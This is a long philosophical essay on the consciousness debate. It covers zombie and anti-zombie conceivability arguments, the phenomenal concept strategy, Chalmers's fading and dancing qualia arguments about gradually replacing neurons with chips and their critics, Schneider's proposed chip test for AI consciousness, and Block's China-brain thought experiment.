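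The zombie argument has an unstated premise, that someone is conscious in the dualist's sense. Illusionists can reject it without disputing the usual premises. The philosopher Katalin Balog makes this premise explicit in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem* by rewriting the argument's conclusion as "if there is phenomenal experience, physicalism is false". An illusionist can accept this conditional and conclude that, since physicalism is true, there is no phenomenal experience.

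Dualists reply that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience, since a pain that seems to hurt does hurt. Illusionists answer that "seems" is ambiguous. If it means that someone judges that she is in pain, her judgement could be false. If it means that she feels pain, the dualist has assumed what the illusionist denies. This answer is consistent, and the zombie argument can't refute it, because the existence of experience is one of the argument's premises. But illusionists ask people to give up what they are most certain of for the sake of a theory, and the independent evidence for physicalism would have to be extremely strong to justify that.

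### Identities that we know only by observation

Type-B physicalists accept that we have experiences and that reasoning alone could not rule out zombies. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin argue that what we can know affects what we can conceive but not what is possible, which depends on what things are. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, nothing could have firing C-fibres and no pain, even though we could only have discovered this through observation.

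Physicalists also explain why zombies are so easy to conceive. On their account, we use one mental faculty to think about conscious states and another to think about physical states. Nothing in either faculty stops us from thinking of C-fibres firing without pain, even if pain and the firing are the same state.

Dualists reply that this identity would be unlike that of water and H2O. Twin Earth is a possible world, even if we misdescribe it, but if Hill and McLaughlin are right, there is no possible world that we are misdescribing when we conceive of zombies. Chalmers calls a truth of this kind a strong necessity. Reasoning alone cannot establish it, but it would hold whichever possible world turned out to be actual. Chalmers's example is the view that an omniscient being exists in every possible world, although nobody could prove this by reason. On this view, when we conceive of a world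 without such a being, we are not conceiving of any possible world. Type-B physicalists need at least one strong necessity, as an exception to Chalmers's principle that whatever is conceivable is possible.

A single exception would look arbitrary unless physicalists could explain why it occurs only here. Many believe they can explain it by how we think about our own experiences.

### The phenomenal concept strategy

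A phenomenal concept is one we use to think of an experience in terms of what it is like. Brian Loar argued that such concepts are recognitional, like the concept a hiker forms when she learns to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing its botany. If she later reads about that kind in a textbook and doesn't realise it is the one she knows, she will have two concepts of the same kind of plant.

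In the cactus case a dualist can still find two properties, because the hiker identifies the plant by how it looks to her and the botanist by its structure. Loar held that phenomenal concepts are different because we identify pain by the painful feeling itself, not by some further property of the feeling. On his view, someone can therefore think of a brain state as pain, and separately as the firing of C-fibres, without there being two properties. Loar wrote that properties are "constituted by the world and not by our concepts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so dualists need to justify moving from two concepts to two properties.

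David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. We can refer to a word by putting the word itself between quotation marks. Similarly, someone thinking about her present experience forms a thought like "that state: ...", with the experience itself filling the blank.

Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) develops this into what she calls the constitutional account. When someone thinks about a pain while she is having it, the thought is about that pain because the pain is part of it. Most concepts don't work this way, since a thought about water contains no water. On this account, zombies are conceivable because the concept of pain doesn't refer by way of any description, so no description of the brain, however complete, can contradict the claim that there is no pain. The account also explains why neuroscience seems to leave something out. We learn a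 great deal about what pain is like by having it, but nothing about its causes or function, which are what neuroscience describes.

If this is right, we should expect even purely physical beings to find zombies conceivable. Physicalists still couldn't explain experience the way they explain water, but they could explain why no such explanation is available.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no version of this strategy can work. Let C be the special feature that the physicalist attributes to our phenomenal concepts. Let E be our epistemic situation, which covers whether our beliefs about experience are true, whether they are justified, and whether they amount to substantial knowledge. The argument then runs:

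1. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate of us that lacks C, or we can't.
2. If we can, then the physical facts do not explain why we have C, for the same reason that they do not explain why we are conscious.
3. If we can't, then the zombies that we conceive of have C. But they do not share E, so C does not explain E.
4. So either C has no physical explanation, or C does not explain E.

The strategy needs both explanations. If C has no physical explanation, the physicalist has only replaced one gap with another. If C doesn't explain E, she hasn't explained why we face a gap. Chalmers assumes here only that zombies are conceivable, which type-B physicalists accept, and not that they are possible.

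The most disputed claim is that zombies do not share our epistemic situation. Chalmers imagines a debate in a zombie world between an "eliminativist", who says that people are conscious only in the sense of having certain functions, and a "realist", who says that they are also conscious in a further sense. If humans had this debate, type-B physicalists and dualists would both side with the realist. But in the zombie world the eliminativist seems to be right, so zombies have false beliefs where we have true ones.

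He makes the same point with a zombie version of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. When Zombie Mary first sees a tomato, she becomes able to sort red things from others and to think "I am in this state now". Mary also learns what it is like to see red, but Zombie Mary has nothing of that kind to learn.

Some physicalists reply that zombies might have states of their own, which Chalmers calls "schmenomenal", and might know them just as well as we know our experiences. Papineau adds that silicon zombies could point out that humans lack what the zombies have, since humans are not made of silicon. Chalmers answers that such beings, if we can conceive of them, have an inner life as rich as ours but different, whereas the zombies we have in mind have a far poorer one. His argument requires only that beings with the poorer kind be conceivable.

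### Balog's answer and the stalemate

Balog accepts that C has no physical explanation under one description and does not explain E under another, but she denies that this harms physicalism. Suppose that C is the fact that our thoughts about present experiences contain those experiences. In physical terms, this means that a thought contains a certain brain state. Physics can explain that, but it doesn't explain why Mary learns something when she sees red. In phenomenal terms, C means that the thought contains an experience that feels a certain way. This explains why Mary learns something, but physics cannot explain C under this description.

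If physicalism is true, these are two descriptions of one fact, and Chalmers has found a second gap between descriptions, not a gap in reality. The constitutional account would then explain this second gap in the same way as the original one.

Chalmers had already objected that this makes the strategy useless. Physicalists can dismiss the second gap only if they already think such gaps are harmless, and then they could have dismissed the original gap without any theory of concepts. Balog replies that Chalmers is also arguing in a circle, because he assumes that a gap in explanation shows a gap in reality, which the strategy disputes. She calls the result a stalemate, because each side can defeat the other if allowed its own starting assumption, and she thinks a stalemate is enough to keep physicalism viable.

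Balog seems to be right that the dilemma does not refute her position. But the strategy was supposed to provide a physical explanation of the gap that might persuade an undecided person, and it does not. Such a person has to compare the two theories as wholes, as Balog herself recommends, for example by asking how each accounts for the effects of experience on behaviour.

*The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem* suggests that physicalism and dualism are both true, and that they describe the same reality in two conceptual schemes, each with its own notions of property, law and possibility. A dualist who calls zombies possible would then not be contradicting a physicalist who calls them impossible. The proposal would explain why neither side can win, but it is hard to accept because both sides believe they are talking about the same possibilities.

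### The zombie philosopher

Balog had earlier, in 1999, used zombies to argue against the zombie argument. A zombie copy of our world contains a zombie Chalmers, who writes the same books and concludes that physicalism is false, although it is true in his world. His argument is valid, so one of its premises must be false. Balog argued that if the premises are true when human philosophers state them, the corresponding premises are also true when zombies state them. One of the human premises must therefore be false too, and she rejected the one that moves from conceivable to possible.

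Chalmers replies that the zombie's mistake lies in the unstated premise that someone is conscious, which is true when he says it and false when his zombie twin does. Balog thinks the zombie is telling the truth, because its word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states. To make this plausible, she imagines "Yogis", conscious humans who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though those states don't feel like anything. Zombies might recognise their states in the same way. Chalmers objects that a Yogi who enters a new state learns almost nothing, only that this sort of state is this sort of state, whereas Mary learns something substantial.

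Whether Balog's argument works therefore depends on what a zombie's words refer to, and philosophers disagree about that as much as they do about zombies. Balog now accepts that her objection does not work against one version of the zombie argument, in which "conceivable" means that we can form a clear and distinct conception of a zombie world, not just that we cannot rule one out. She now replies to that version that we also cannot rule out purely physical minds.

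### Anti-zombies and the mirror argument

*The anti-zombie argument* (Frankish, 2007) turns this idea into an exact counterpart of the zombie argument. A bare physical duplicate of a human has all of the human's physical properties and no non-physical ones. An anti-zombie is a bare physical duplicate that has the same experiences as the human and lives in a world that is a bare physical duplicate of ours. If physicalists are right, we are anti-zombies.

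| Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
|---|---|
| Zombies are conceivable. | Anti-zombies are conceivable. |
| If zombies are conceivable, they are possible. | If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible. |
| If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical. | If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical. |
| So consciousness is not physical. | So consciousness is physical. |

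The third premise about anti-zombies is justified in moving from what is possible to what is actual, though the move may seem too strong. In an anti-zombie's world, the physical features are enough on their own to guarantee experience. Our world has the same physical features, so they guarantee experience here too.

The two conclusions contradict each other, and zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. Exactly one possible world contains everything physical in ours and nothing else. If its inhabitants have experience, zombies are impossible, and if they lack it, anti-zombies are. So if whatever is conceivable is possible, zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be conceivable.

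Dualists must therefore say that anti-zombies are inconceivable. Many people find it hard to imagine that a feeling could be nothing but a physical process. Frankish answers that this difficulty is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but we can't rule out either by reasoning alone.

Another reply is that the two acts of conceiving differ. To conceive of a zombie, we need to think of only one world, but to conceive of physicalism being true, we seem to need the claim that no possible world contains zombies. A reader named Manolo, commenting on the philosopher Richard Brown's *The Conceivability of Shombies*, compared this to the way it is much harder to establish that all crows are black than to refute it by finding one white crow. Brown answered that we need to conceive of only one world here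 too, one in which consciousness is completely physical. It then follows that there are no zombie worlds, just as the possibility of zombies implies that there are no anti-zombie worlds. This answer seems right, and it also works against Chalmers, who had used a similar reply against earlier versions of the argument.

Frankish adds that to rescue the zombie argument, dualists would need a proof that anti-zombies are inconceivable that avoids two problems. A proof that relies on the conceivability of zombies begs the question, and one that refutes physicalism by itself makes the zombie argument unnecessary. He doubts that any proof avoids both.

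Douglas Campbell, Jack Copeland and Zhuo-Ran Deng, in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, extend the objection to every argument that starts from the conceivability of one claim and concludes that a rival claim is impossible. They include Descartes's argument that mind and body are distinct, Kripke's argument about pain, and the argument that God exists because a necessarily existing God is conceivable. Each has a mirror argument:

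1. The rival claim is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, it is possible.
3. So it is possible.

In the zombie case, the rival claim is that a world with all our physics and nothing more has all our experiences. A dualist who could find a contradiction in this claim could refute physicalism directly, without the zombie argument. Campbell and colleagues compare her use of the argument to a burglar breaking down a door to unlatch a window from inside, then going back out and climbing in through the window. If she can't find a contradiction, they say, she has no better reason to accept her own first premise than that of the mirror argument.

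Chalmers had suggested that dualists could answer the mirror argument by saying that we don't know whether physicalism is conceivable. Campbell and colleagues reply that this uncertainty does not help. If the dualist is 70% confident that physicalism contains a hidden contradiction, she should be 70% confident that her own argument is redundant and 30% confident that the mirror argument defeats it, which leaves no chance that her argument succeeds.

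This reply goes too far, since an undiscovered, more direct proof doesn't make an argument redundant. Mathematicians often have good reason to believe that a claim is false before anyone has derived a contradiction from it. A dualist who finds zombies much more clearly conceivable than anti-zombies can infer that the idea of an anti-zombie contains a hidden contradiction. But a physicalist with the opposite impression can make the opposite inference, and the zombie argument gives neither of them a reason to change their view.

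Frankish and Brown draw different conclusions from this. Frankish thinks the natural conclusion is that conceivability does not entail possibility, so both arguments fail at the same step. This suits type-B physicalists. Brown, who calls anti-zombies "shombies", is willing to keep the link between conceivability and possibility, but objects to the inference from "zombies seem conceivable to me" to "zombies are ideally conceivable". Shombies seem conceivable too, and only one of the two can be ideally conceivable. He thinks that people's intuitions follow the theory they already accept, and that philosophers should "deprioritize" such arguments and work on specific theories of consciousness and on brain science. He points out that chemists discovered by experiment that water is H2O, even if someone could in principle have deduced it.

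Another commenter, John Gregg, asked him what a brain scan could show that would decide the matter. This is a serious difficulty, because a dualist who thinks that laws of nature link brain states to experiences expects the same scans as a physicalist. Balog, a physicalist, also sees no good reason to think that empirical evidence can break the tie.

Cortesi (2026) argues in *The Conceivability Wars* that the two sides are less evenly matched than defenders of shombies suppose. Chalmers's version of the zombie argument seems to assume what Cortesi calls phenomenal essentialism, the view that someone who thinks of pain by how it feels can grasp what pain essentially is. Cortesi argues that this view is very plausible, and that it conflicts with holding both that zombies are ideally inconceivable and that experience is nothing over and above the physical. Physicalists who use shombies to conclude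 that zombies are inconceivable must therefore explain phenomenal essentialism away, or accept that experience depends on the physical but is distinct from it.

Cortesi grants that physicalism may be true, and he sets aside type-B physicalists, who think that zombies are conceivable. Balog's work gives them a reply. On her account, when someone feels pain, the property itself is present in her thought. In that sense she grasps its nature, but she does not grasp it as physical. This account is less helpful to physicalists who think that zombies will turn out to be inconceivable, because they have to show how someone could reason from a complete description of the brain to what the pain is like.

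## The functionalist argument from replacing neurons one by one

Zombies can't show whether experience depends on the brain's living tissue or on the way its parts affect one another, because a zombie has the same tissue and the same organisation as a human. A more useful case is a being with the organisation but without the tissue. In his best-known argument about such beings, Chalmers imagines replacing an ordinary person's neurons one at a time until the person becomes one.

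### Organisational invariance

Chalmers argues that if a system has experiences, then any functional duplicate of it has experiences of exactly the same kind. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance.

Strict functionalists say that an experience simply is a functional state, so the principle of organisational invariance would hold under any laws of nature. Chalmers claims only that it holds under the laws of our world. Being able to conceive of a silicon copy without experience may therefore be grounds for objecting to functionalism, but not to organisational invariance.

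Chalmers also explains why his argument could not be turned into a proof of functionalism. It assumes that the original person is conscious, which logic alone cannot establish for any brain. At most, the argument might show that if one system with a certain organisation has experience, every system with that organisation does.

The principle doesn't imply that anyone could build a silicon duplicate. Some philosophers doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does, and if they are right, the principle implies nothing about silicon.

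Critics of the principle usually describe a system with the right organisation, such as the population of China standing in for a brain's neurons, and appeal to the intuition that it could not feel anything. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. Intuitions about finished systems do little to settle the dispute, so he asks what would happen to experience as a brain's neurons were replaced one by one.

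### Fading Qualia

To refute the idea that a silicon duplicate of himself would have no experience, Chalmers starts by assuming it. He calls the duplicate Robot and imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers convert the chemical and electrical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back into chemical and electrical signals. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals that the original neuron would have sent.

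In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and can communicate with each other digitally, without converting signals. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain. If the glial cells that surround neurons also contribute to the processing, chips replace those cells too. Every system in the series has the same organisation, so they all behave alike.

Suppose Chalmers is at a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting, and has a throbbing headache. Robot, in the same seat, says and does the same things but experiences nothing. Experience must then end somewhere along the series, either suddenly or gradually.

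If experience ends suddenly during the replacement, one neuron makes the difference between rich experience and none. An experimenter could switch a person's experience off and on by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. The same reasoning applies to replacements inside a neuron, so a few molecules might be enough. Chalmers can't disprove this, but he finds it very implausible because any particular threshold would be arbitrary and the laws of nature would contain a jump unlike any we know of. Even in physical systems where a tiny change has a huge effect, the effect varies continuously with the cause, so there are intermediate cases.

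Sebastián and Martínez (2024) challenged this step with an equation for the vividness of experience. In their model, losing a very small number of active neurons can make a vivid state unstable, and vividness then falls to zero. Mogensen replies in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that vividness in their model still passes through every intermediate value as it falls, so it does not jump.

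If experience instead fades gradually, some system in the middle, which Chalmers calls Joe, has faint experiences. Where Chalmers sees bright red uniforms, Joe sees pale pink ones. He hears the loud crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as a very mild twinge. But Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, so he exclaims at the bright uniforms, complains about the noise and says that his head is throbbing. If judging is a matter of how a system functions, he also sincerely judges that what he says is true. He is conscious and thinks clearly, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and reflection could not correct him.

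Chalmers accepts that there is no contradiction in this. He objects that, as far as we know, conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences correctly when they are rational and paying attention. Joe can tell as many shades apart as ever, whereas in familiar cases of fainter or poorer experience, behaviour differs too. Someone who is falling asleep has fainter experiences, but she also responds less and does not insist that she is wide awake. A dog probably has a poorer experience of colour than we do, and it is also worse at telling colours apart.

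Some patients who have lost their sight make mistakes as large as Joe's, denying that they are blind and describing what they claim to see. Chalmers replies that these patients have impaired judgement and tend to invent explanations, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

Chalmers allows for a range of intermediate cases, and he objects to what a being in the middle of that range would be like. His argument therefore differs from the old puzzle about the heap of sand, though the two may look similar. In that puzzle, someone removes one grain at a time and "proves" that a single grain is a heap, which depends on ignoring borderline cases.

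Chalmers concludes that experience does not fade, and that Robot is conscious. His conclusion also applies if tiny people, rather than silicon chips, replace the neurons. These people could then combine their tasks, each keeping written records of the components he was responsible for, until one person did everything by consulting marks on paper. Chalmers thinks this system would also have the original experiences if it kept the same causal organisation, although the person doing the work would not share them. Many people will find this harder to believe than Joe's mistake, and they can reasonably count it against the argument.

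### Searle's patient who cannot cry out

The philosopher John Searle imagined the replacement from the patient's side in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As the chips go in, the patient is amazed to find that her experience is shrinking and that she has lost control of her behaviour. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out, "I'm going totally blind," but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. If this is possible, a patient's experience can fade without her being mistaken about it, even though she can't tell anyone.

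Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could be the basis of her new beliefs, her amazement or her wish to cry out. Her remaining neurons fire just as they would have without the operation. If that activity used to support the thought that this is a nice basketball game, it is hard to see how it could now support the thought that she is trapped in a horror film. The chips are no better candidate, since Searle doubts that they support any mental life at all.

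This seems decisive against the story as Searle tells it, unless one believes in a mind that can think independently of the brain. It is less clear that Joe must share all of his original's beliefs. In his reply to the phenomenal concept strategy, Chalmers argued that a zombie lacks some of our knowledge about experience even though it functions just as we do. So he already accepts that what a being knows about its experience doesn't depend only on how it functions. Perhaps Joe's private thought "it looks like *this*" refers to pink and is true. Even then, Joe would not be alarmed and would still call the uniforms vivid.

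### Dancing Qualia

The Fading Qualia argument does not rule out inverted qualia. Suppose a silicon duplicate has experience but sees blue where its original sees red. The systems between them might see a series of intermediate colours. None of these systems would be badly wrong about its experience, because each would have experiences as intense and varied as it claimed.

Chalmers therefore uses a different argument, which compares systems in which chips make up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the brain. Red and blue are so different that nobody could get from one to the other in ten steps each too small to notice. So two neighbouring systems in this series must have noticeably different experiences, although no more than a tenth of their parts differ. In the argument, one of them is Chalmers, who sees red, and the other is Bill, who sees blue.

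Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head, as a backup to the neural circuit that does the same job. The backup receives the same inputs as the neural circuit and keeps in step with it, but has no effect on the rest of the brain, so Chalmers still sees a red apple on his desk. Then someone flips a switch that disconnects the neural circuit and connects the backup. Chalmers is now just like Bill, apart from some idle tissue, so the apple should look blue to him. If someone flips the switch back and forth, red and blue should "dance" before his eyes.

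Chalmers would not notice any of this, even while staring at the apple. His brain's organisation develops exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch, so he could not start in surprise or think that something odd had happened. He finds it extremely implausible that an attentive, rational person's experience could change so much without the person noticing. The argument also applies to absent qualia, in which case the switch would take him from vivid to faint experience and back.

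Chalmers adds that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to us now, because the molecules in a brain are constantly changing and natural selection favors preserving only their function. A biological theorist can reply that replacing molecules with others of the same kinds leaves the tissue living, while replacing neurons with silicon does not. Chalmers says that function is the only principled place to draw a line, but a line between neurons and chips does not seem obviously less principled.

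The argument has some small gaps, most of which Chalmers points out himself. It can't rule out an inversion between two very similar shades of red, because nobody would expect to notice a tenth of that difference. It doesn't directly apply to a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than a brain, since a circuit from one would not work in the other. It also doesn't cover colours at the edge of vision that a person is not attending to. Chalmers thinks it would be odd if experience depended on material in these cases and nowhere else.

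He also keeps the replaced part small, because if the switch replaced half of the brain, one might say that it created a new person. Nobody would expect a new person to notice a change.

### A change of experience and an experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, think that this problem arises however small the circuit is. They imagine a man called Bob with a silicon copy of his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what he sees. They use the name CarboBob for the whole system that includes the original cortex, and SiliBob for the one that includes the copy. When the switch connects the copy, CarboBob's red experience gives way to SiliBob's blue one, so there has been a change of experience. It does not follow that either system experiences a change. For that, SiliBob would have to compare his blue apple with the red one that CarboBob saw.

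They argue that he could not do so. People probably remember how something looked by reusing some of the brain mechanisms they used to see it. SiliBob's mechanisms are silicon, so he remembers the apple as having looked blue a moment ago. As far as he can tell, it has always been blue, and he is right to report no change.

To make this more intuitive, they imagine a switch that destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly replaces it with a silicon copy. The new brain would be exactly the same even if no earlier brain had existed, so it cannot feel any change from the earlier brain's experiences.

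This is a good objection to the Dancing Qualia argument. Chalmers needs a single subject who ought to notice something, and he doesn't show that there is one. But anyone who accepts the objection must also accept that a person's colour experiences could change from hour to hour while her memories changed to match. Chalmers was worried about this sceptical possibility, and van Heuveln and colleagues don't make it less likely.

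The objection also doesn't work against Fading Qualia. Suppose the silicon cortex produces faint experiences instead of blue ones. SiliBob might remember the apple as always having looked faint, and so notice no change. But he would still judge that it looks vivid *now*, and he would be wrong just as Joe is, without comparing anything with the past. Chalmers at first thought Dancing Qualia was the stronger argument, even against absent qualia, but by 2010, as Mogensen notes, he considered Fading Qualia stronger.

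### Whether Joe is malfunctioning

Much then depends on whether a being like Joe is implausible. Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that Joe's mistake is not surprising, because the processes by which he introspects are misfiring completely, which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense of the word. Chalmers says that Joe cannot be malfunctioning because he is functionally identical to a healthy person. Block replies that this begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether a being can match a healthy person in every functional respect and still have something wrong with its mind.

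Schwitzgebel (2024) makes a similar criticism in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers's argument is meant for people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, so these people must already doubt that such statements are reliable when they come from a silicon brain. Joe's brain is partly silicon, so they could doubt his statements too. We could extend our trust in the original person along the series towards Robot, or extend our doubts about Robot back towards the person. The only reason Chalmers gives for starting with trust is that introspection is reliable in ordinary brains.

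Schwitzgebel uses a deliberately crude model of introspection to show how Joe's mistake would come about. Suppose that one part of the brain detects what a person is experiencing by sending queries to the other parts. When it queries the visual areas about an experience of red, they send back a signal. Chips that replace the visual areas will send back the same signal, because engineers designed them to do so. The introspecting part will then report an experience of red whether or not there is one. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. Even a person with excellent eyesight would call the tree green, and nobody would find that baffling.

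Introspection may not work like this. It might not involve a separate part of the brain, and some philosophers think that an introspective judgement contains the experience it is about and so can't be wrong. Schwitzgebel answers that a doubter who holds this view should ask whether Joe is introspecting at all, or only doing whatever Robot does when it says it is conscious.

These objections show only that someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue should expect beings like Joe to make this kind of mistake, so such beings are not a problem for that view. The objections do not show that experience would fade. Some people may also expect fading without thinking that living tissue matters. Integrated information theory ties experience to causal structure, and *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues that the position of two of its defenders, Tononi and Koch,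 implies gradual fading. Chalmers's argument is left with an appeal to simplicity. As Schwitzgebel grants, it would be neater if the person, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all correct about their experiences. This gives Chalmers some support, but less than he claims, because the people he hopes to persuade suspect that nature is not neat in this respect.

### Mogensen's series without fading

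Mogensen tries to defend a biological theory without accepting that anyone makes Joe's mistake. On the theory he considers, a vivid experience of the basketball game, which he calls E, is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, much as water is H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact proportion of living neurons that something must contain to count as a brain.

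He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold while keeping the shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue on the pedestal is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, it can become indeterminate whether a system has E, even though the system never has a different, fainter experience.

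Suppose there are a hundred systems, from X<sub>1</sub>, the original person, to X<sub>100</sub>, Robot, and that the borderline cases run from X<sub>31</sub> to X<sub>69</sub>.

| System | "It has E" | "It has some other experience instead" |
|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>30</sub> | True | False |
| X<sub>31</sub> to X<sub>69</sub> | Neither true nor false | False |
| X<sub>70</sub> to X<sub>100</sub> | False | False |

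Mogensen explains this using supervaluationism, a theory on which a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. In this example, there are forty acceptable ways to make "brain" precise. On the strictest, the last system with a brain is X<sub>30</sub>, and on the loosest, it is X<sub>69</sub>.

"X<sub>40</sub> has E" is true on thirty of the forty, "X<sub>50</sub> has E" on twenty, and "X<sub>60</sub> has E" on ten. So the claim that a system has E becomes gradually less true along the series, even though no system has a dimmer experience than the one before it.

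The experience also doesn't disappear suddenly, in the sense that we can't truly say of any particular replacement that it ended the experience. "X<sub>50</sub> has E and X<sub>51</sub> does not" is true on only one of the forty ways of drawing the line, and the same goes for every other pair of neighbours in the borderline region.

It is indeterminate whether Joe, who might be X<sub>50</sub>, has the original vivid experience, and he certainly has no other, so he no longer counts as a conscious being who mistakes pink for red. We cannot truly say of any system in the series that it is conscious and wrong about its experience. Joe may wrongly believe that he is *determinately* conscious, but Chalmers's evidence that people judge their experiences correctly comes from people who are clearly conscious, so we can't infer from it how well a borderline case would judge.

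The reply has to work whichever neurons are replaced first. If chips replace only the neurons that process vision, one might expect Joe to go on hearing the crowd while seeing nothing. He would then be conscious but badly mistaken, since he would still claim to see the game. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. On this view, the neurons that process sound produce an experience of sound only as part of a pattern that spans the brain. If it is indeterminate whether that pattern is brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears anything.

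Someone blind from damage to the visual cortex is in a different position, because the pattern of activity across her brain no longer includes any visual information, though it is still clearly brain activity.

This assumption, known as holism, is controversial, but Chalmers has accepted it, with some reservations. A critic could reject it by claiming that activity in a small visual area is enough for a visual experience. But such activity might not be available for the person to report, in which case even people with nothing wrong with them can have experiences that introspection misses, and that would undermine Chalmers's argument in another way. Mogensen allows that there may be reasons to reject holism that do not undermine the argument in this way.

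Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover. If they are right, there is a last system with a brain, and on this theory a vivid experience ends there abruptly. Mogensen argues that this needn't be mysterious either. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing less hard each time, the writing becomes fainter until nothing is left on the page, but the socks it describes never become paler. Similarly, whatever carries the experience might degrade while the reds and yellows it represents stay bright, until nothing is left to represent them. However, readers and their conventions settle whether faint marks still count as a sentence, and it is not obvious what would settle the matter for an experience.

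Chalmers would reject the idea of borderline experience, since he thinks a mouse either has some experience or has none. Mogensen answers that this is close to assuming that biological theories are false, because "brain activity" is vague. He also points out that conscious animals evolved from unconscious ones by tiny steps, and it is hard to believe that experience began at exactly one of them.

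That is a good reason to accept borderline cases between faint experience and none, but Mogensen needs stranger cases. It has to be indeterminate whether X<sub>50</sub> is experiencing a loud, colourful basketball game or nothing at all, with every state in between ruled out. People who think that an experience just is brain activity can accept this as a consequence of how we use the word "brain". A dualist who thinks that a law of nature adds experience to living tissue would find it much harder to accept, since a fundamental law can hardly depend on a vague word. Mogensen's reply therefore shows that identity theorists can escape the argument, but not everyone who thinks that biology matters can use it as easily.

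### Schneider's chip test

In principle, someone could try the operation and ask the subject what it was like. Chalmers saw no point in this because he thought we already know the subject would report no change. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed such an operation in a 2019 book as a test of whether a given kind of chip can support consciousness.

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a test in which doctors temporarily suppress the activity of a small part of the subject's brain and have a chip take over its function. The subject then introspects. If some part of her experience has disappeared or changed, she says so and the doctors stop. If she notices no loss, they go on to the next part. If chips eventually replace the whole brain and she never notices a loss, Schneider thinks we have good reason to believe that the chips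 support consciousness.

Schneider worries that people may one day want to replace their brains with more durable hardware. If the hardware does not support experience, they will in effect be killing themselves while their friends notice nothing. She would not trust a fully silicon person who claimed to be conscious, but she would trust someone who had just received one small chip, because losing such a small part of the brain is unlikely to eliminate either intelligence or consciousness. The chips therefore have to be smaller than any region that a serious theory considers crucial for consciousness.

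She does not treat a failed test as proof that silicon is unsuitable, since the engineers may have made a bad chip. She also excludes chips designed to deceive the subject.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the subject's report would be the same whatever happened to her experience. Suppose a chip replaces the brain region that normally produces her feeling of thirst. If the chip works as intended, it sends the rest of her brain the same signals the region would have sent, including any she relies on when she introspects. She will sincerely say that she still feels thirsty, even if the chip wasn't designed to deceive.

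Schneider might reply that her chips would not duplicate neurons exactly, which she thinks is impossible, so the subject's report could change. But that change would show only that the chip had altered the signals. The engineers would try to improve the chip, and once it sent the right signals, the subject would stop complaining whether or not her experience had returned.

Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an "audience problem". People who trust a silicon brain's reports about its own experience do not need the test, and people who distrust them have no good reason to trust a half-silicon brain's reports. Replacing the brain slowly does not help, because a gradual loss can be easier to miss. They think the test might still persuade someone with very particular doubts about silicon, or be useful alongside other tests. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) applies the same objection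 to neural replacement in general. The processes that lead to the subject's report run as before, so she would give the same report even if she had lost all experience.

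## The biological argument that the right organisation is not enough

The critics of neural replacement explain how someone could reasonably doubt that a silicon brain has experience, but not why it would lack experience. Some philosophers describe systems that have the right organisation but seem obviously mindless. Others look for something in living tissue that a copy in another material would lack.

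### The population of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow head with little men living in it. Inside the head are a bank of lights connected to nerves from the sense organs and a row of buttons that control the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter that stands for the current state of the whole system. Each man has one simple task. One, for example, waits until the card reads G and a particular light comes on, then presses a particular button and changes the card to M. Together, the men carry out a complete table of rules for how some real person would respond to any input in any state. If that person is the coffee drinker, the body will say that it loves the smell of coffee, even if none of the men has ever heard of coffee.

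Block then replaced the little men with the population of China. The government persuades a billion citizens to take part for an hour. Each has a two-way radio link to other citizens and to the artificial body, and satellites display the state letter to everyone. A functionalist who thinks that following the table is enough for a mind must say that this system has one for the hour, and that stamping on the body's foot causes a pain that no citizen feels. Block doubted that the system would have any mental states, especially qualia. Philosophers call this the absent qualia argument.

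Block anticipated Chalmers's reply that a mass of neurons is no less odd a place to find experience than the population of China. He argued that we know from our own case that brains can have experience, which outweighs any feeling that they couldn't, but we have no such knowledge about the Chinese system. This explains why we should be more confident about brains, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that the Chinese system lacks experience. The only reason so far is that the idea seems absurd, and the same feeling would mislead us about brains.

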